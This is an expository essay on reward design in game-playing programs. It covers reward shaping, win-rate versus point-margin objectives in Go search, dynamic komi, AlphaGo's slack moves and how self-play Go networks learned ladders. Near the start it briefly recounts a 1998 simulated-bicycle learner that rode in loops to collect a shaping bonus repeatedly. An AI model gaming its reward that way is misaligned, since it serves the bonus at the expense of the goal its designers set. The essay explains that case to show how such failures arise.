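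The same sum explains why the extra rewards do not change the choice of move partway through a game. From any position *s*, the extra rewards still to come add up to −Φ(*s*), whichever move the player chooses. Subtracting the same number from the value of every move leaves their order unchanged. Strictly, the theorem covers one learner in a fixed environment, which for a board game means a fixed opponent. But the cancellation holds in every finished game, whoever plays it, so the result carries over to self-play.

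The shaping reward gives the learner earlier feedback. The learner gets +3 at move 41, when the capture happens, instead of waiting for the end of the game. This helps a program that updates its estimates after each move, as TD-Gammon did. It would not help a program that trains only on the total for the whole game, as AlphaGo Zero did with its single result, because the shaping reward does not change that total.

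Rewards of other forms can go badly wrong. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a seemingly sensible bonus along the way, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. A bonus based on a potential would have added up to zero over the loop, because the loop ends where it began.

So, in theory, material can guide a learner without becoming its aim. The theorem concerns the best possible play and doesn't guarantee what a real network will have learned after a given number of games. A poor potential, such as one that overvalues captures, can still slow learning.

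### From average score to win counts

Go programs also came to the choice between points and wins through a method that at first involved no neural network. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that chose its moves by playing out random continuations of the game. Schraudolph and colleagues described its play as respectable though inefficient, and cited it as evidence that a program without built-in knowledge of Go could work in principle. Consistent with this, their 2001 chapter reported that their own networks could learn a surprising amount of basic Go from a few thousand games of random moves. Bruno Bouzy, a French computer scientist, and others developed Brügmann's approach further in the early 2000s.

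A basic program of this type plays many random games, or playouts, from the position after each candidate move. The random players avoid filling their own eyes, since otherwise no group would be safe. The program scores the board at the end of each playout and chooses the move with the highest average margin. Because it evaluates only finished positions, it needs no rules of thumb for judging unfinished ones, which had been the main obstacle in Go.

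In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone and the French program MoGo counted wins in their playouts rather than averaging the margins, and later programs did the same. Averaging seems natural because each playout produces a margin anyway. The following made-up case shows how the two measures can disagree after ten playouts for each of two moves.

| Move | Wins | Losses | Average margin | Win rate |
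|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, each by 1 point | 1, by 10 points | (9 − 10) / 10 = −0.1 | 90% |
| B | 2, each by 50 points | 8, each by 2 points | (100 − 16) / 10 = +8.4 | 20% |

A program that averages points plays B, even though only A gives a good chance of winning. One that counts wins plays A. In *SAI* (2018), Morandin, Amato and colleagues argued that such choices are why a program like AlphaGo Zero would play worse if its training simply replaced the result with the margin.

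Wins by 50 points are common in playouts because a random player often fails to save a large group in danger, even when one obvious move would save it. A move like B may be only a threat that any competent opponent would answer. When the opponent in a playout ignores the threat and loses heavily, averaging points credits the move with the full margin, while counting wins credits it the same as for any other win.

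The average is also less steady than the win rate. B's whole lead comes from two playouts, and without them its average would be −2. From these ten results, the 8.5-point difference between the averages has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be luck. The difference between the win rates is 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 16.

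A designer could also reward both the result and the margin, giving 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus *c* times the margin. Move A is then worth 0.8 − 0.1*c* and move B is worth −0.6 + 8.4*c*, so the program switches to B once *c* exceeds about 0.165. At that weight, 12 points are worth about as much as the difference between winning and losing. With a small enough weight, the margin decides only between moves that are nearly equal in win rate. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, objected to such mixtures because somebody has to set the weight by hand, and proposed ranking the outcomes of games instead.

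Go programs became much stronger in 2006, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from counting wins, because Monte Carlo tree search arrived at the same time. Plaat credits the tree search, and recalls that it worked much better in Go than minimax, the older method that assumes best play from both sides at every step. The case for wins rests more on the reasoning above and on the fact that competing teams kept using them. Morandin and colleagues treated it as settled that the margin is the less robust signal, and noted that the strongest programs had generally used wins ever since the first successful ones.

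### Far ahead and far behind

Programmers soon noticed that programs that counted wins played strangely when they were far ahead or far behind. Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with several stones on the board, put them in that situation from the first move. A program with a large handicap in its favour would waste its advantage until a strong opponent caught up. Petr Baudiš, a Czech programmer, blamed a "low signal-to-noise ratio", and Althöfer, a mathematician in Jena, quoted his words approvingly in a reply.

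A little algebra shows how the signal fades. Suppose the win rate *p* depends on the expected lead α through an S-shaped curve, which is the model that Morandin and colleagues later used:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\alpha}}$$

β is how steeply the win rate *p* rises with each point, and one extra point changes *p* by about β*p*(1 − *p*). If β = 0.2, for example, an extra point adds about 5 percentage points in an even position, but only about 0.2 percentage points with a 23-point lead, where the win rate is already 99%.

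The random variation between playouts also shrinks near 99%, but more slowly. To distinguish two moves that differ by one point, with a gap of two standard errors, a program needs about 800 playouts per move in the even position and about 20,000 in the position near 99%. If it has time for only a few thousand, it chooses between the two moves almost at random in the second position and may lose a point each time. A program that is 23 points behind has the same problem and cannot tell a stubborn defence from a hopeless one. Averaging the margin avoids this problem because a point counts the same at any score.

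Baudiš's remedy was to change the komi during the game, a technique he called *dynamic komi*. The program adds points to one side's score at the end of each playout before it records who won. In the example, it would give the losing side 23 extra points. The win rate would return to 50%, and each point would again change it by 5 percentage points. The program still counts wins, so it keeps the steadiness that this brings.

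Baudiš's master's thesis in Prague, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), distinguished two ways of choosing the extra komi. Linear compensation, for handicap games, starts with an amount based on the number of handicap stones and reduces it steadily, so that the program is playing with the actual komi by the later stages. Situational compensation raises or lowers the extra komi according to how far ahead or behind the program appears to be in its current search.

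Both have to avoid overshooting. If the program is 23 points ahead and gives its opponent 30, its win rate drops to about 20%, and it starts to take risks as if it were losing. The search tree also stores averages, so changing komi in the middle of a search mixes wins under the old count with wins under the new one. Baudiš compared several schemes on a strong program, and the results led him to a conjecture about how well a search tree withstands such changes.

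In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly named dynamic komi as one of three notable original improvements in their open-source program Pachi, which played evenly against advanced human players. Morandin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the first attempt to make a program maximise its chance of winning under a variable points bonus had given unclear results, but they thought the idea sound and built their own program, SAI, around it. Programs still had trouble with endgames in 2015, when Pachi and another strong program, Fuego, missed the best move in some positions in tests on modified problems from a Go magazine.

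People had been adjusting komi by hand. Althöfer discussed dynamic komi controlled by a human operator, and Go players who use programs for analysis do something similar. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120*, a website about a famously difficult old Go problem, advises readers to set the komi so that the program is slightly behind but able to catch up, because the program then suggests more useful moves. Readers have to repeat the analysis with different settings because the right komi changes as the sequence goes on.

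Dynamic komi is easy to add to a program that relies on random playouts, because it can rescore each finished game under a different komi. A value network produces no finished board to rescore. The first AlphaGo's value network was trained on games with a komi of 7.5 and estimated the chance of winning only at that komi.

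## AlphaGo's slack moves, 2016 to 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match in Seoul. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes its self-play training, which rewarded only the result of each game. Professionals who watched the match found several slack moves, where AlphaGo gave up points it could have kept, and disagreed about whether these were mistakes.

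### Points given away in Seoul

All five games ended in resignation, so there were no final scores. The evidence that AlphaGo gave up points comes from professionals who analyzed the positions and from the program's own win rates, which DeepMind later published.

In game 2, AlphaGo's move 167 looked to commentators like a blunder that let Lee back into the game. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the match, suggested reading such slack moves as a declaration of victory. Lee resigned 44 moves later, more than ten points behind according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had risen through the second half of the game, while the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

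Tanguy Chouard, a *Nature* editor who reported from Seoul, wrote that AlphaGo sometimes lost material because it played for winning positions rather than territory. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association told him that the odd-looking moves may have led Lee to underrate the program early in game 1.

The best-documented game is the fifth. In September 2016, DeepMind published long commentaries by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, with the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (American Go E-Journal, 2016). Their *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's win rate in this game as 56% after move 26, 84% after move 90 and 92% at move 144, but Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* describes the game as close until the end. Both accounts can be right, because Lee was only about 2.5 points behind when he resigned at move 280, with only half-point moves left.

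In the forum thread that yamiyodare had started, Bill Spight pointed out a slack move in that endgame. At move 264 AlphaGo could choose between two *reverse sente* moves, which take away a profitable threat the opponent was about to make. It played the one worth 1 point instead of the one worth 1.25. Spight called this a misstep and not a mistake, since it did not lose the game and may not even have lost a point. The example is tiny but clear, because the two moves differed in little else.

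A much larger loss earlier in the game is harder to classify. At move 58 AlphaGo forced an exchange that killed one of its own groups. Fan and colleagues checked the program's data and found that the win rate had barely changed. They argued that the dead stones were still very useful, since they soon helped White make a large gain nearby. Hassabis called the episode a bad mistake, and the commentator Michael Redmond, an American professional, estimated the loss at about five points. AlphaGo was not far ahead at the time, so it had no surplus points to give up. The steady win rate could mean that the compensation was real, or that the program had misjudged the fight both before and after the exchange.

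### Half a point against Ke Jie

In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. It won the first game, as White, by half a point after 289 moves. The American Go E-Journal reported that, in Redmond's analysis, AlphaGo led from fairly early on. At the press conference, Hassabis explained that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning rather than its margin, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

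A half-point result alone is weak evidence, as it was for Lee Changho. The early lead makes this one more suggestive, and Redmond found better evidence in a series of videos on games that AlphaGo had played against itself. He often saw the winning side lose points carelessly in the endgame. According to one viewer's summary of the series, the leader might be a point or two ahead with twenty moves to go and finish only half a point ahead, but it never lost the game this way. Redmond's theory was that the program aims only to win, and the win is already certain by this stage. His observation is an expert's impression, without a count of how often this happened, but its details match what the search should do.

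### How a search comes to give up points

After its search, AlphaGo plays the move that collected the most visits. Wu gives the rule for KataGo, whose shape AlphaGo's rule shares. Each playout goes to the move *m* that scores highest on

$$V_m + k\,P_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

Here *V* is the average value the search has found after the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *T* is the total number of visits to all the moves, and *k* is a constant that Wu sets to 1.1.

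When every sensible move wins, *V* is close to 1 for all of them, and only the second term can separate them. Each visit to a move shrinks that term, so the search keeps returning to the move with the fewest visits relative to its *P*. Wu notes in a footnote that if *V* is constant, playouts end up roughly proportional to *P*. The program therefore plays the move its policy network favoured before the search.

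In practice the values are never exactly equal, because the estimates contain errors. Suppose White is 8.5 points ahead near the end of a game and has three sensible moves. Move A keeps the whole lead, B cuts it to 6.5 points and C cuts it to 4.5. Every other move loses the game. (Under area counting, a point that changes hands moves the margin by two.) The policy probabilities and values below are invented, and the visit counts follow from the formula with 1,600 playouts.

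| Move | Lead afterwards | Policy probability | Visits if all three have value 0.98 | Visits if the network overrates B at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 45% | 758 | 644 |
| B | 6.5 | 35% | 590 | 742 |
| C | 4.5 | 15% | 252 | 214 |

When the values are equal, the program plays A only because the policy network gave it a higher probability. An error of 0.01 in the value of B, or half a percentage point of win probability, is enough to make the program play B and lose two points.

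If White leads by only half a point, with the same three moves and policy probabilities, B and C lose the game. If the search gives them values of −0.98, A receives about 1,590 of the 1,600 visits. The program therefore plays A, though it could give up points when it led by 8.5. Its lead can shrink from 8.5 points through 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5 to 0.5, but no further, because another slack move would lose the game. This would produce the pattern that Redmond described.

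In 2016 AlphaGo's policy network had learned to imitate strong human players from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and it predicted their moves 57% of the time. Such players usually keep their points, so the policy alone should have produced fairly ordinary endgame moves. AlphaGo's stranger ones probably came from small errors in its evaluation, which gave equal weight to the value network and to fast playouts to the end of the game. The playouts scored a win by half a point the same as a win by thirty. AlphaGo Zero's policy network learned instead to match how often earlier searches had visited each move. A habit of slack moves in won positions could then persist, since no part of the training penalised it.

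### Indifference, safety and desperation

The mechanism above is indifference, in which a program gives up points and gets nothing for them. In Hassabis's explanation in Wuzhen, the program instead gives up points to reduce risk. During the Seoul match, DeepMind illustrated this with a choice between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half, where AlphaGo would take the second. Strong human players such as Lee Changho make the same trade. The two explanations can be distinguished by checking whether the move that lost points raised the chance of winning.

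In yamiyodare's thread, Spight described a definite rule for trading points for safety, the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp's *sentestrat*. Go theorists call the value of the largest move on the board the temperature, and a player who follows sentestrat answers any move by the opponent that raises it. Barring a ko or a mistake, the opponent can then gain no more than the current temperature. Spight thought the strategy worth considering for a player who is far enough ahead.

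AlphaGo seems to have played move 100 in game 5 against Lee for safety. Its win rate was about 85%, and it did not try to defend its territory in the centre. After some exchanges at the bottom, it played a solid one-space jump. Fan and colleagues concluded that such a solid move could only mean the program was very optimistic about the result.

Other moves that seem to play safe turn out to be mistakes. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, analyses a game that AlphaGo played against itself shortly before the Seoul match. They call White's move 126 very strange and a definite loss of territory. They write that AlphaGo might like clear positions, but that this move "must be called a mistake". The win rates support their judgement. Black's was 56% after move 106 and 53% after move 133, so White had no lead to protect.

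Ten moves later White seemed to give away points again, but the professionals changed their minds about this move after hours of study. They found that without the exchange at move 136, Black would later have had a favourable capturing threat. Zhou then found a way for Black to trap three white stones anyway, but the professionals found that White did well even if those stones died. White's win rate reached 65% a few moves later. Two world champions needed hours to find the purpose of this move, so a viewer who counts slack moves by eye during a live game will count too many.

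The best evidence for indifference therefore comes from the last stage of the game, when almost nothing can go wrong and giving up points cannot make a win safer. Examples include move 264 against Lee and the endgames that Redmond described. Hassabis's account is accurate about what the program maximises, but it fits those moves less well because a program that is already certain to win has no risk left to reduce.

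Wild moves when behind have another cause. For a program scored only on whether it wins, a large defeat is no worse than a small one. If solid play is certain to lose by half a point, an invasion that works one time in twenty is the better move, even if it loses by thirty points the other nineteen times. People also gamble when they are behind. In the self-play game, White's win rate was between 65% and 80% when Black played move 153, which Fan and colleagues called an absolute loss and attributed to desperation.

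In game 4 against Lee, AlphaGo played moves that were too bad to be sensible gambles. It had given an extremely small probability to Lee's move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 while still estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate collapsed at move 87, and the program played a series of very bad moves until move 101. The British Go Association also describes strange moves towards the end of the game that seemed to test Lee and only lost points. Lee answered them accurately although he was in overtime, and AlphaGo resigned, which it did when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

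Many of the bad moves had a simple answer, so the gamble had hardly any chance of working. The search averages over the opponent's replies, including some that no professional would choose, so it can slightly overvalue a threat with only one good answer. When every solid move has a value near −1, that small error may determine which move AlphaGo plays, much as small errors do when all the moves win.

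### Whether the lost points cost anything

Slack moves don't lower the program's chance of winning if its estimate is right. A true win probability already allows for the mistakes that the program may make later, so if a larger lead offered useful protection against them, the move that kept it would have a higher probability and the search would favor that move. In the final moves the search can often read the game to its end, which leaves little room for error. Spight expected that any strong program would have found the larger move at 264 if the game had depended on it.

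Earlier in the game, the estimate can be wrong without the program detecting it. Suppose White estimates that it is 8.5 points ahead, but it has misjudged a group and its real lead is 4.5. White still wins if it keeps its points, but if it gives away eight because it still expects to win by half a point, it loses by 3.5. Robert Jasiek made this objection in yamiyodare's thread and pointed to move 79 of game 4 as the kind of reading error that a larger lead would help AlphaGo offset.

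The most careful reply in the thread came from lightvector, the forum name of David Wu, who later wrote KataGo. He recalled such games by the program Zen, from when it played at a strong amateur level. Zen sometimes had a blind spot that made it too optimistic about one part of the board. This did not matter while Zen was far enough ahead, but it then gave away points elsewhere until the blind spot lost it the game.

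Wu still thought that programmers were right to ignore the problem. He argued that giving up points loses a game only when the program wrongly judges that it doesn't need them. Making the evaluation more accurate prevents those losses and also makes the program stronger everywhere else. In practice, counting wins had worked far better than any measure of expected points anyone had tried.

His argument about where to put the effort was probably sound in 2017, but he concedes that slack moves cost games for a program with blind spots. Another player in the thread, Uberdude, answered that this problem was no longer confined to amateur-level programs. In the 2017 World Go Championship, Zen was playing at the level of top professionals and, in another professional's judgment, led Park Junghwan of South Korea by about the size of the komi. It lost part of its lead, probably through slack moves,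 then misjudged some stones at the top of the board and lost the game.

The win probability that the program maximises is also hard to interpret. Wu compared the estimate from playouts to the chance of winning if both players played "weird drunk" blitz games at a middling amateur level, and the value network's estimate to the chance in such games between stronger amateurs. Spight preferred to count in points, partly because he could put a limit on an error in points but saw no obvious limit on an error in such a probability.

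### What users lost

The oldest complaint was about handicap games, and Baudiš had tried to address it with dynamic komi. AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. When Silver and colleagues let its opponents start with four free moves, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. These programs were much weaker than AlphaGo, so the experiment gives little evidence of how it would do in handicap games against opponents strong enough to hold on to an early advantage.

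Training for one set of rules caused another problem. Wu writes that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go had a fixed board size and fixed rules, so they could not adjust to a different komi. If White wins by half a point at a komi of 7.5, White would lose the same board by half a point at the Japanese komi of 6.5. Slack play makes this worse because it tends to shrink the lead until the difference in komi can change the winner. Uberdude listed confusion over komi and over Chinese and Japanese rules among the causes of Zen's loss to Park.

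Students of the endgame were affected most. In the example with the 8.5-point lead, moves A, B and C all have a value of about 0.98, so a student who asks the program to compare them cannot see that C loses four points, which could decide another game. Spight thought that people who counted points probably still judged some part of the endgame better than the programs did. He suggested that a program of AlphaGo's type could learn general endgame play and tutor people in it, but nobody had yet built one.

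Another member of the thread, uPWarrior, proposed a way to fix endgame play without changing the program's goal. One network would estimate the chance of winning and another the margin. If they ranked different moves first, the program would choose the one with the larger expected margin, provided that this reduced the chance of winning by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01 percentage points. Later programs used the margin in other ways, and researchers measured how many slack moves this removed.

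### Won endings in chess

Chess has no winning margin, but a program trained only on results can take longer than necessary to win. With a king and queen against a lone king, nearly every move keeps the win, so the values are all close to 1 and the search has no basis for choosing a move that brings checkmate closer. The program may move its pieces back and forth, or promote a pawn to a knight when a queen would win faster. Samuel's checkers program had the same problem with two kings against one.

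Chess limits the delay because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approaches, some moves lead to a draw while others still win, so the program's value estimates for them differ and it starts to make progress. It then plays like a Go program whose lead has shrunk to half a point.

Users of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers train by AlphaZero's method, often saw it play aimlessly in won positions. In 2020 its developers added an output to the network that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The network learns this from finished self-play games, where the true number is known. The search adds a small bonus to moves that should shorten the game when the program is winning, or prolong it when the program is losing.

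The bonus has an upper limit, so it only decides between moves of nearly equal value. Suppose, with invented figures, that one move has a value of 0.990 and should win in 15 more moves, while another has a value of 0.992 and should win in 60. A bonus of 0.001 for each move saved, with a limit of 0.03, raises the faster win to 1.020, so the program plays it. A third move that forces a draw in five moves has a value of 0, and the program would not choose it even with the full bonus of 0.03.

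The moves-left output is an auxiliary target that the search also uses to choose moves. It favors faster wins, as Samuel's small discount on distant scores did in 1959. Neither method rewards material, so a queen sacrifice that leads to a quick checkmate still ranks above a slower win that keeps the queen.

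## The order in which outcome-only Go programs learned, 2017 to 2019

AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and never trained on a human game, so its progress can show which ideas a program learns first by itself. The progress of the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol cannot, because that version started by imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero even had to learn not to fill its own eyes, a move that all previous programs had excluded in advance, according to Silver and colleagues.

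### Three days of AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues gave the hour of training for several of their observations of the first run, which lasted three days. The game counts below are estimates that assume the run's 4.9 million games were played at a steady rate.

| Hour | Games so far | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 million | The program concentrates greedily on capturing stones |
| 10 | 0.7 million | Its most common corner sequence is a weak one |
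| 19 | 1.3 million | Its play has the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 24 | 1.6 million | By now it has beaten a program with the same network trained on human moves |
| 36 | 2.5 million | It is stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 47 | 3.2 million | Its most common corner sequence is one that professionals often play |
| 70 | 4.8 million | A balanced game, with several battles and a complicated ko fight, ends in a half-point win for White |

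*Influence* is the effect that strong stones have on distant parts of the board. The sequence at hour 47 was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point where the third lines from the two edges meet. AlphaGo Zero later replaced the usual continuation with a previously unknown one.

Early in this timeline, the programs learned about stones first and then territory, much like children who learn through the capture game, even though nothing in their training rewarded captures.

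A likely reason is that for very weak players, capturing is almost the same as winning. Two nearly random players cannot wall off an area and keep it, so the final count is mostly stones on the board. They place stones in turn, so the player who has lost fewer to capture has more left, which is the arithmetic behind antti's prisoner rule. A network trained only to predict the winner of such games would therefore learn to value captures. Captures are also easy to detect, since the liberties of a single stone are right next to it. This explanation is an inference from the rules, and Silver and colleagues did not test it.

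"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" lists ideas that AlphaGo Zero discovered as it went from random moves to expert play, including tactics, ko, endgame play, capturing races and the initiative. It does not give the training hour at which the program learned each one, so we cannot tell, for example, whether AlphaGo Zero understood capturing races before endgames. It gives no hour for ladders either, and notes only that they came much later.

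### How far the published games can be trusted

The descriptions of play at 3, 19 and 70 hours come from the caption to one figure, which shows the first 80 moves of three games. The researchers chose these games from millions and had good reason to choose clear examples. They did not publish a count of captures per game during training, which would have shown when the greedy phase began and ended.

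The captions still reflect expert judgement, since Fan Hui co-wrote the paper. The researchers published the three games in full, and longer games from regular intervals during the run, so other strong players could check the descriptions. The contrast between hour 3 and hour 70 is so large that a biased choice of games is unlikely to have produced it. Finer claims, such as that the program learned life and death at about the same time as territory, depend much more on which game the researchers picked for hour 19.

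The evidence on corners is firmer because the researchers counted how often five human *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, appeared in self-play, and recorded when each first appeared. A first appearance is weak evidence that the program had learned a sequence. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to how often its search had visited them, and the search included extra noise to encourage variety, so a sequence could appear once by luck. Some of the five stayed rare throughout the run, and the frequency scale for one of them stops at 0.0025%.

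The most common sequence at each stage is better evidence of what the program preferred. Plaat says the progression is remarkable to human Go players, who will remember discovering the same joseki. The program's progression does resemble a human's, but people usually learn joseki from books and teachers, in an order chosen by someone else.

Two officers of the American Go Association, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson, commented on the result in *Nature* alongside Singh's *A big step for AI* (2017). They found that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, while some of its middle-game judgements were "truly mysterious". Jackson declared a competing financial interest. They compared the finished program with human play, and it could have reached that resemblance after learning in almost any order.

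### One hundred ladders

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook (2019) tested the remark about ladders. They trained a network the same size as AlphaGo Zero's first one on 20 million self-play games. The run took 16 days, with 2,000 graphics processors generating the games, and consisted of 1.5 million training steps of 2,048 positions each. They saved versions of the network during training, which let them give the program the same test at many stages.

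"ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" measured how often each saved version of the program made a move that left it vulnerable to a ladder. The test positions came from 100 games with ladders that an earlier prototype had played against other programs on an online server. The decisive position from each game, together with its rotations and reflections, gave 800 positions. Each version was tested first with 1,600 playouts per move and then with 6,400.

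The mistake rate went up and down throughout training, but it generally fell while the *learning rate* stayed the same. The learning rate sets how far each step can change the network's parameters. The researchers cut it to a tenth after 500,000 steps and again after a million, and each time the program got worse at ladders before it recovered. Using four times as many playouts generally reduced the mistakes, but even late in training the program still made some with either number of playouts.

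Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, judging by its Elo rating. ELF OpenGo's results suggest that a rising rating can hide setbacks in a single skill. Its rating, based on comparing each version with the one just before, rose fairly steadily, but a comparison of all the versions with one another showed the program getting weaker between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

Tian and colleagues describe the positions in the ladder test as difficult, so the mistake rate is weak evidence of how the program handles an ordinary ladder. The 800 positions contain only 100 different ladders. If the program went wrong in 20 of them, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, so small rises and falls in the curve could be chance. The repeated setbacks after the cuts are harder to explain as chance, although they come from a single training run.

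The prototype played at a superhuman level despite failing at ladders, winning all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and the researchers mention ladders as one weakness behind such drops. Each time, the professionals gained an advantage but could not hold it. A person who misread ladders would be unlikely to come close to that level.

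In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude tested the new network on a ladder from one of the professional games. The old network had favored running from a ladder that worked. The new one stopped favoring this after a few thousand playouts, but Uberdude suspected that it might still make the mistake with around 1,600.

### The same ladder at seven stages

A smaller test used Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained using AlphaGo Zero's method. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, forum member xela took seven of its networks from successive stages of training and gave each 2,000 playouts on two similar positions, one where a ladder works and one where a distant stone breaks it.

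The earliest network got the working ladder wrong. It had trained on about a million and a half games and could challenge strong amateurs, but its search tried ataris from the wrong side and settled on letting the stone escape. Even a million playouts did not change this result. The other six networks got this ladder right.

The results for the broken ladder are odder. The three earliest networks read it out move by move and correctly avoided starting it. The next three started it. The last network avoided it with almost no search.

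| Network | Residual blocks | Policy probability of starting the broken ladder | Playouts spent on starting it, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 |

(A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them.)

Network 116's mistake began with its policy, which gave the other player's escape a probability of only 6%. The search therefore gave the escape 34 playouts. These followed the ladder partway across the board, where the value network put White's chance of winning at 79% without accounting for the stone that broke the ladder. The search then turned to other moves. A weaker policy network would have spread its playouts more widely and found the problem, as the three earlier ones did.

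In this test, the program was right, then wrong, then right again, so there is no single point at which it "learned ladders". The evidence is thin. It comes from one corner pattern with a working ladder and a broken one, and the networks grew from 5 blocks to 40 over the same period, so the test can't separate the effect of more training from that of a larger network. xela himself wanted more positions. Another player, Dave Sigaty, soon found a failure in a later network, 266. He had Black answer the start of the working ladder with a distant stone that broke it. After 1.3 million playouts, the search had tried Black's escape only three times. A much smaller KataGo network, which receives ladder information as input, handled the position within 252 playouts.

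### Why ladders were hard

Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks, whose layers each combine only neighbouring points, are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations. Facebook AI explained that the program would then need extra training for each extra length of ladder, instead of learning one pattern for all lengths.

Facebook AI also blamed the search. A search may give every correct move in a ladder a high probability and still be unlikely to follow the whole sequence. If each of 30 moves had a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 30 would be about 4%, although the search does not actually choose its moves by independent draws. xela's tests show the practical problem. Each playout adds about one new position to the search, and a ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves, so the search needs about 60 playouts on that one line unless the value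 network recognises the outcome sooner.

AlphaGo Zero's convolutional design did not make ladders impossible to learn. In 2017 and 2018 David Wu, under the name lightvector, trained networks only to mark the stones that a ladder would catch, and they learned this easily. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of about ten points, which is close to the limit for networks of that size, because his first layer carried information two points and each block carried it two more. AlphaGo Zero's first network had 39 convolutional layers that each carried information one point, more than twice the number needed to cross the board. However, Wu noted that networks often make poor use of distances they could cover in principle.

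Wu had much less success when he trained networks to predict the next move in human games. They did not learn ladders, even after he added a special block that passed information along the diagonals. He suspected that the games contained too few useful examples. Strong players rarely start a ladder that fails or run from one that works, so a network can predict their moves well by treating every ladder they start as one that works. Checking the far corner would barely improve its predictions.

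The same thing may happen in self-play. xela noticed that some Leela Zero networks gave a low probability to running from a ladder, but a high one to continuing once the stone had started to run. He guessed that by this stage the program seldom ran from a working ladder in its training games, so if a stone had started running, it was usually right to go on. Wu was more optimistic, and expected that a program trained by self-play and told directly which ladders worked would soon stop making such mistakes.

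Later work supports Tian and colleagues' view that design matters. For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Academia Sinica in Taiwan trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games. One network was purely convolutional. The other included three Transformer blocks, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point in a single step.

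The researchers then froze both networks and trained a *probe* on each, a small add-on that used the network's internal activity to predict whether the stones in a ladder would escape. On 166,500 new ladders, the probe was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. They counted uncertain answers as wrong, so the 59% is not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing. The two networks had the same training games and goal, so the gap must come from their design. But both networks learned from human games, so the experiment does not show how much sooner a mixed network would learn ladders in self-play.

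### Learning backwards from the end

Tian and colleagues also asked whether the program learned some stages of a game before others. They expected it to learn the last moves first, since it receives a reward only at the end of the game. A random network's evaluations are useless to the search, but in the last few moves the search can reach the end of the game and count the actual score. Training on those searches should improve the network's evaluation of late positions, which helps the search a few moves earlier, and so on back to the opening.

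To test this, they split the game into moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180. For each stage, they measured how often the network's preferred move matched the stronger prototype's, and how often it matched the professional's move, using 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. The opening lagged behind the other two stages, but the middle and late stages improved at almost exactly the same rate. The researchers described the tendency to learn later stages first as weak.

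Even the lag in the opening may be specific to this run. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and short games dominated the training data. Tian and colleagues attributed the lag to this early problem, which they corrected by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. As another explanation of the order, they suggested that the network quickly learns the easy positions at every stage of the game and then spends the rest of its training on the difficult ones.

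Their test stopped at move 180, so it could also have missed a real backward trend. Many Go games last longer, including AlphaGo's half-point win against Ke Jie. The prediction was strongest for the last few moves of a game, which the test often left out.

Agreement with another player is an imperfect measure of learning. Two strong players will agree less often in the opening than in the endgame, because the opening offers more reasonable choices. ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals levelled off at about 46% after about 125,000 steps, while its strength kept rising for most of the run. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's first network matched 49% of professional moves, compared with 54% for the network trained on human games, although it had beaten that network within the first day.

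Facebook AI's announcement made a much stronger claim, that ELF OpenGo "learns in the opposite direction of human players" and concentrates more on the later stages of the game than on the opening or the middle. The paper's measurements do not support this, since the program's play improved as fast in the middle of the game as in the later part.

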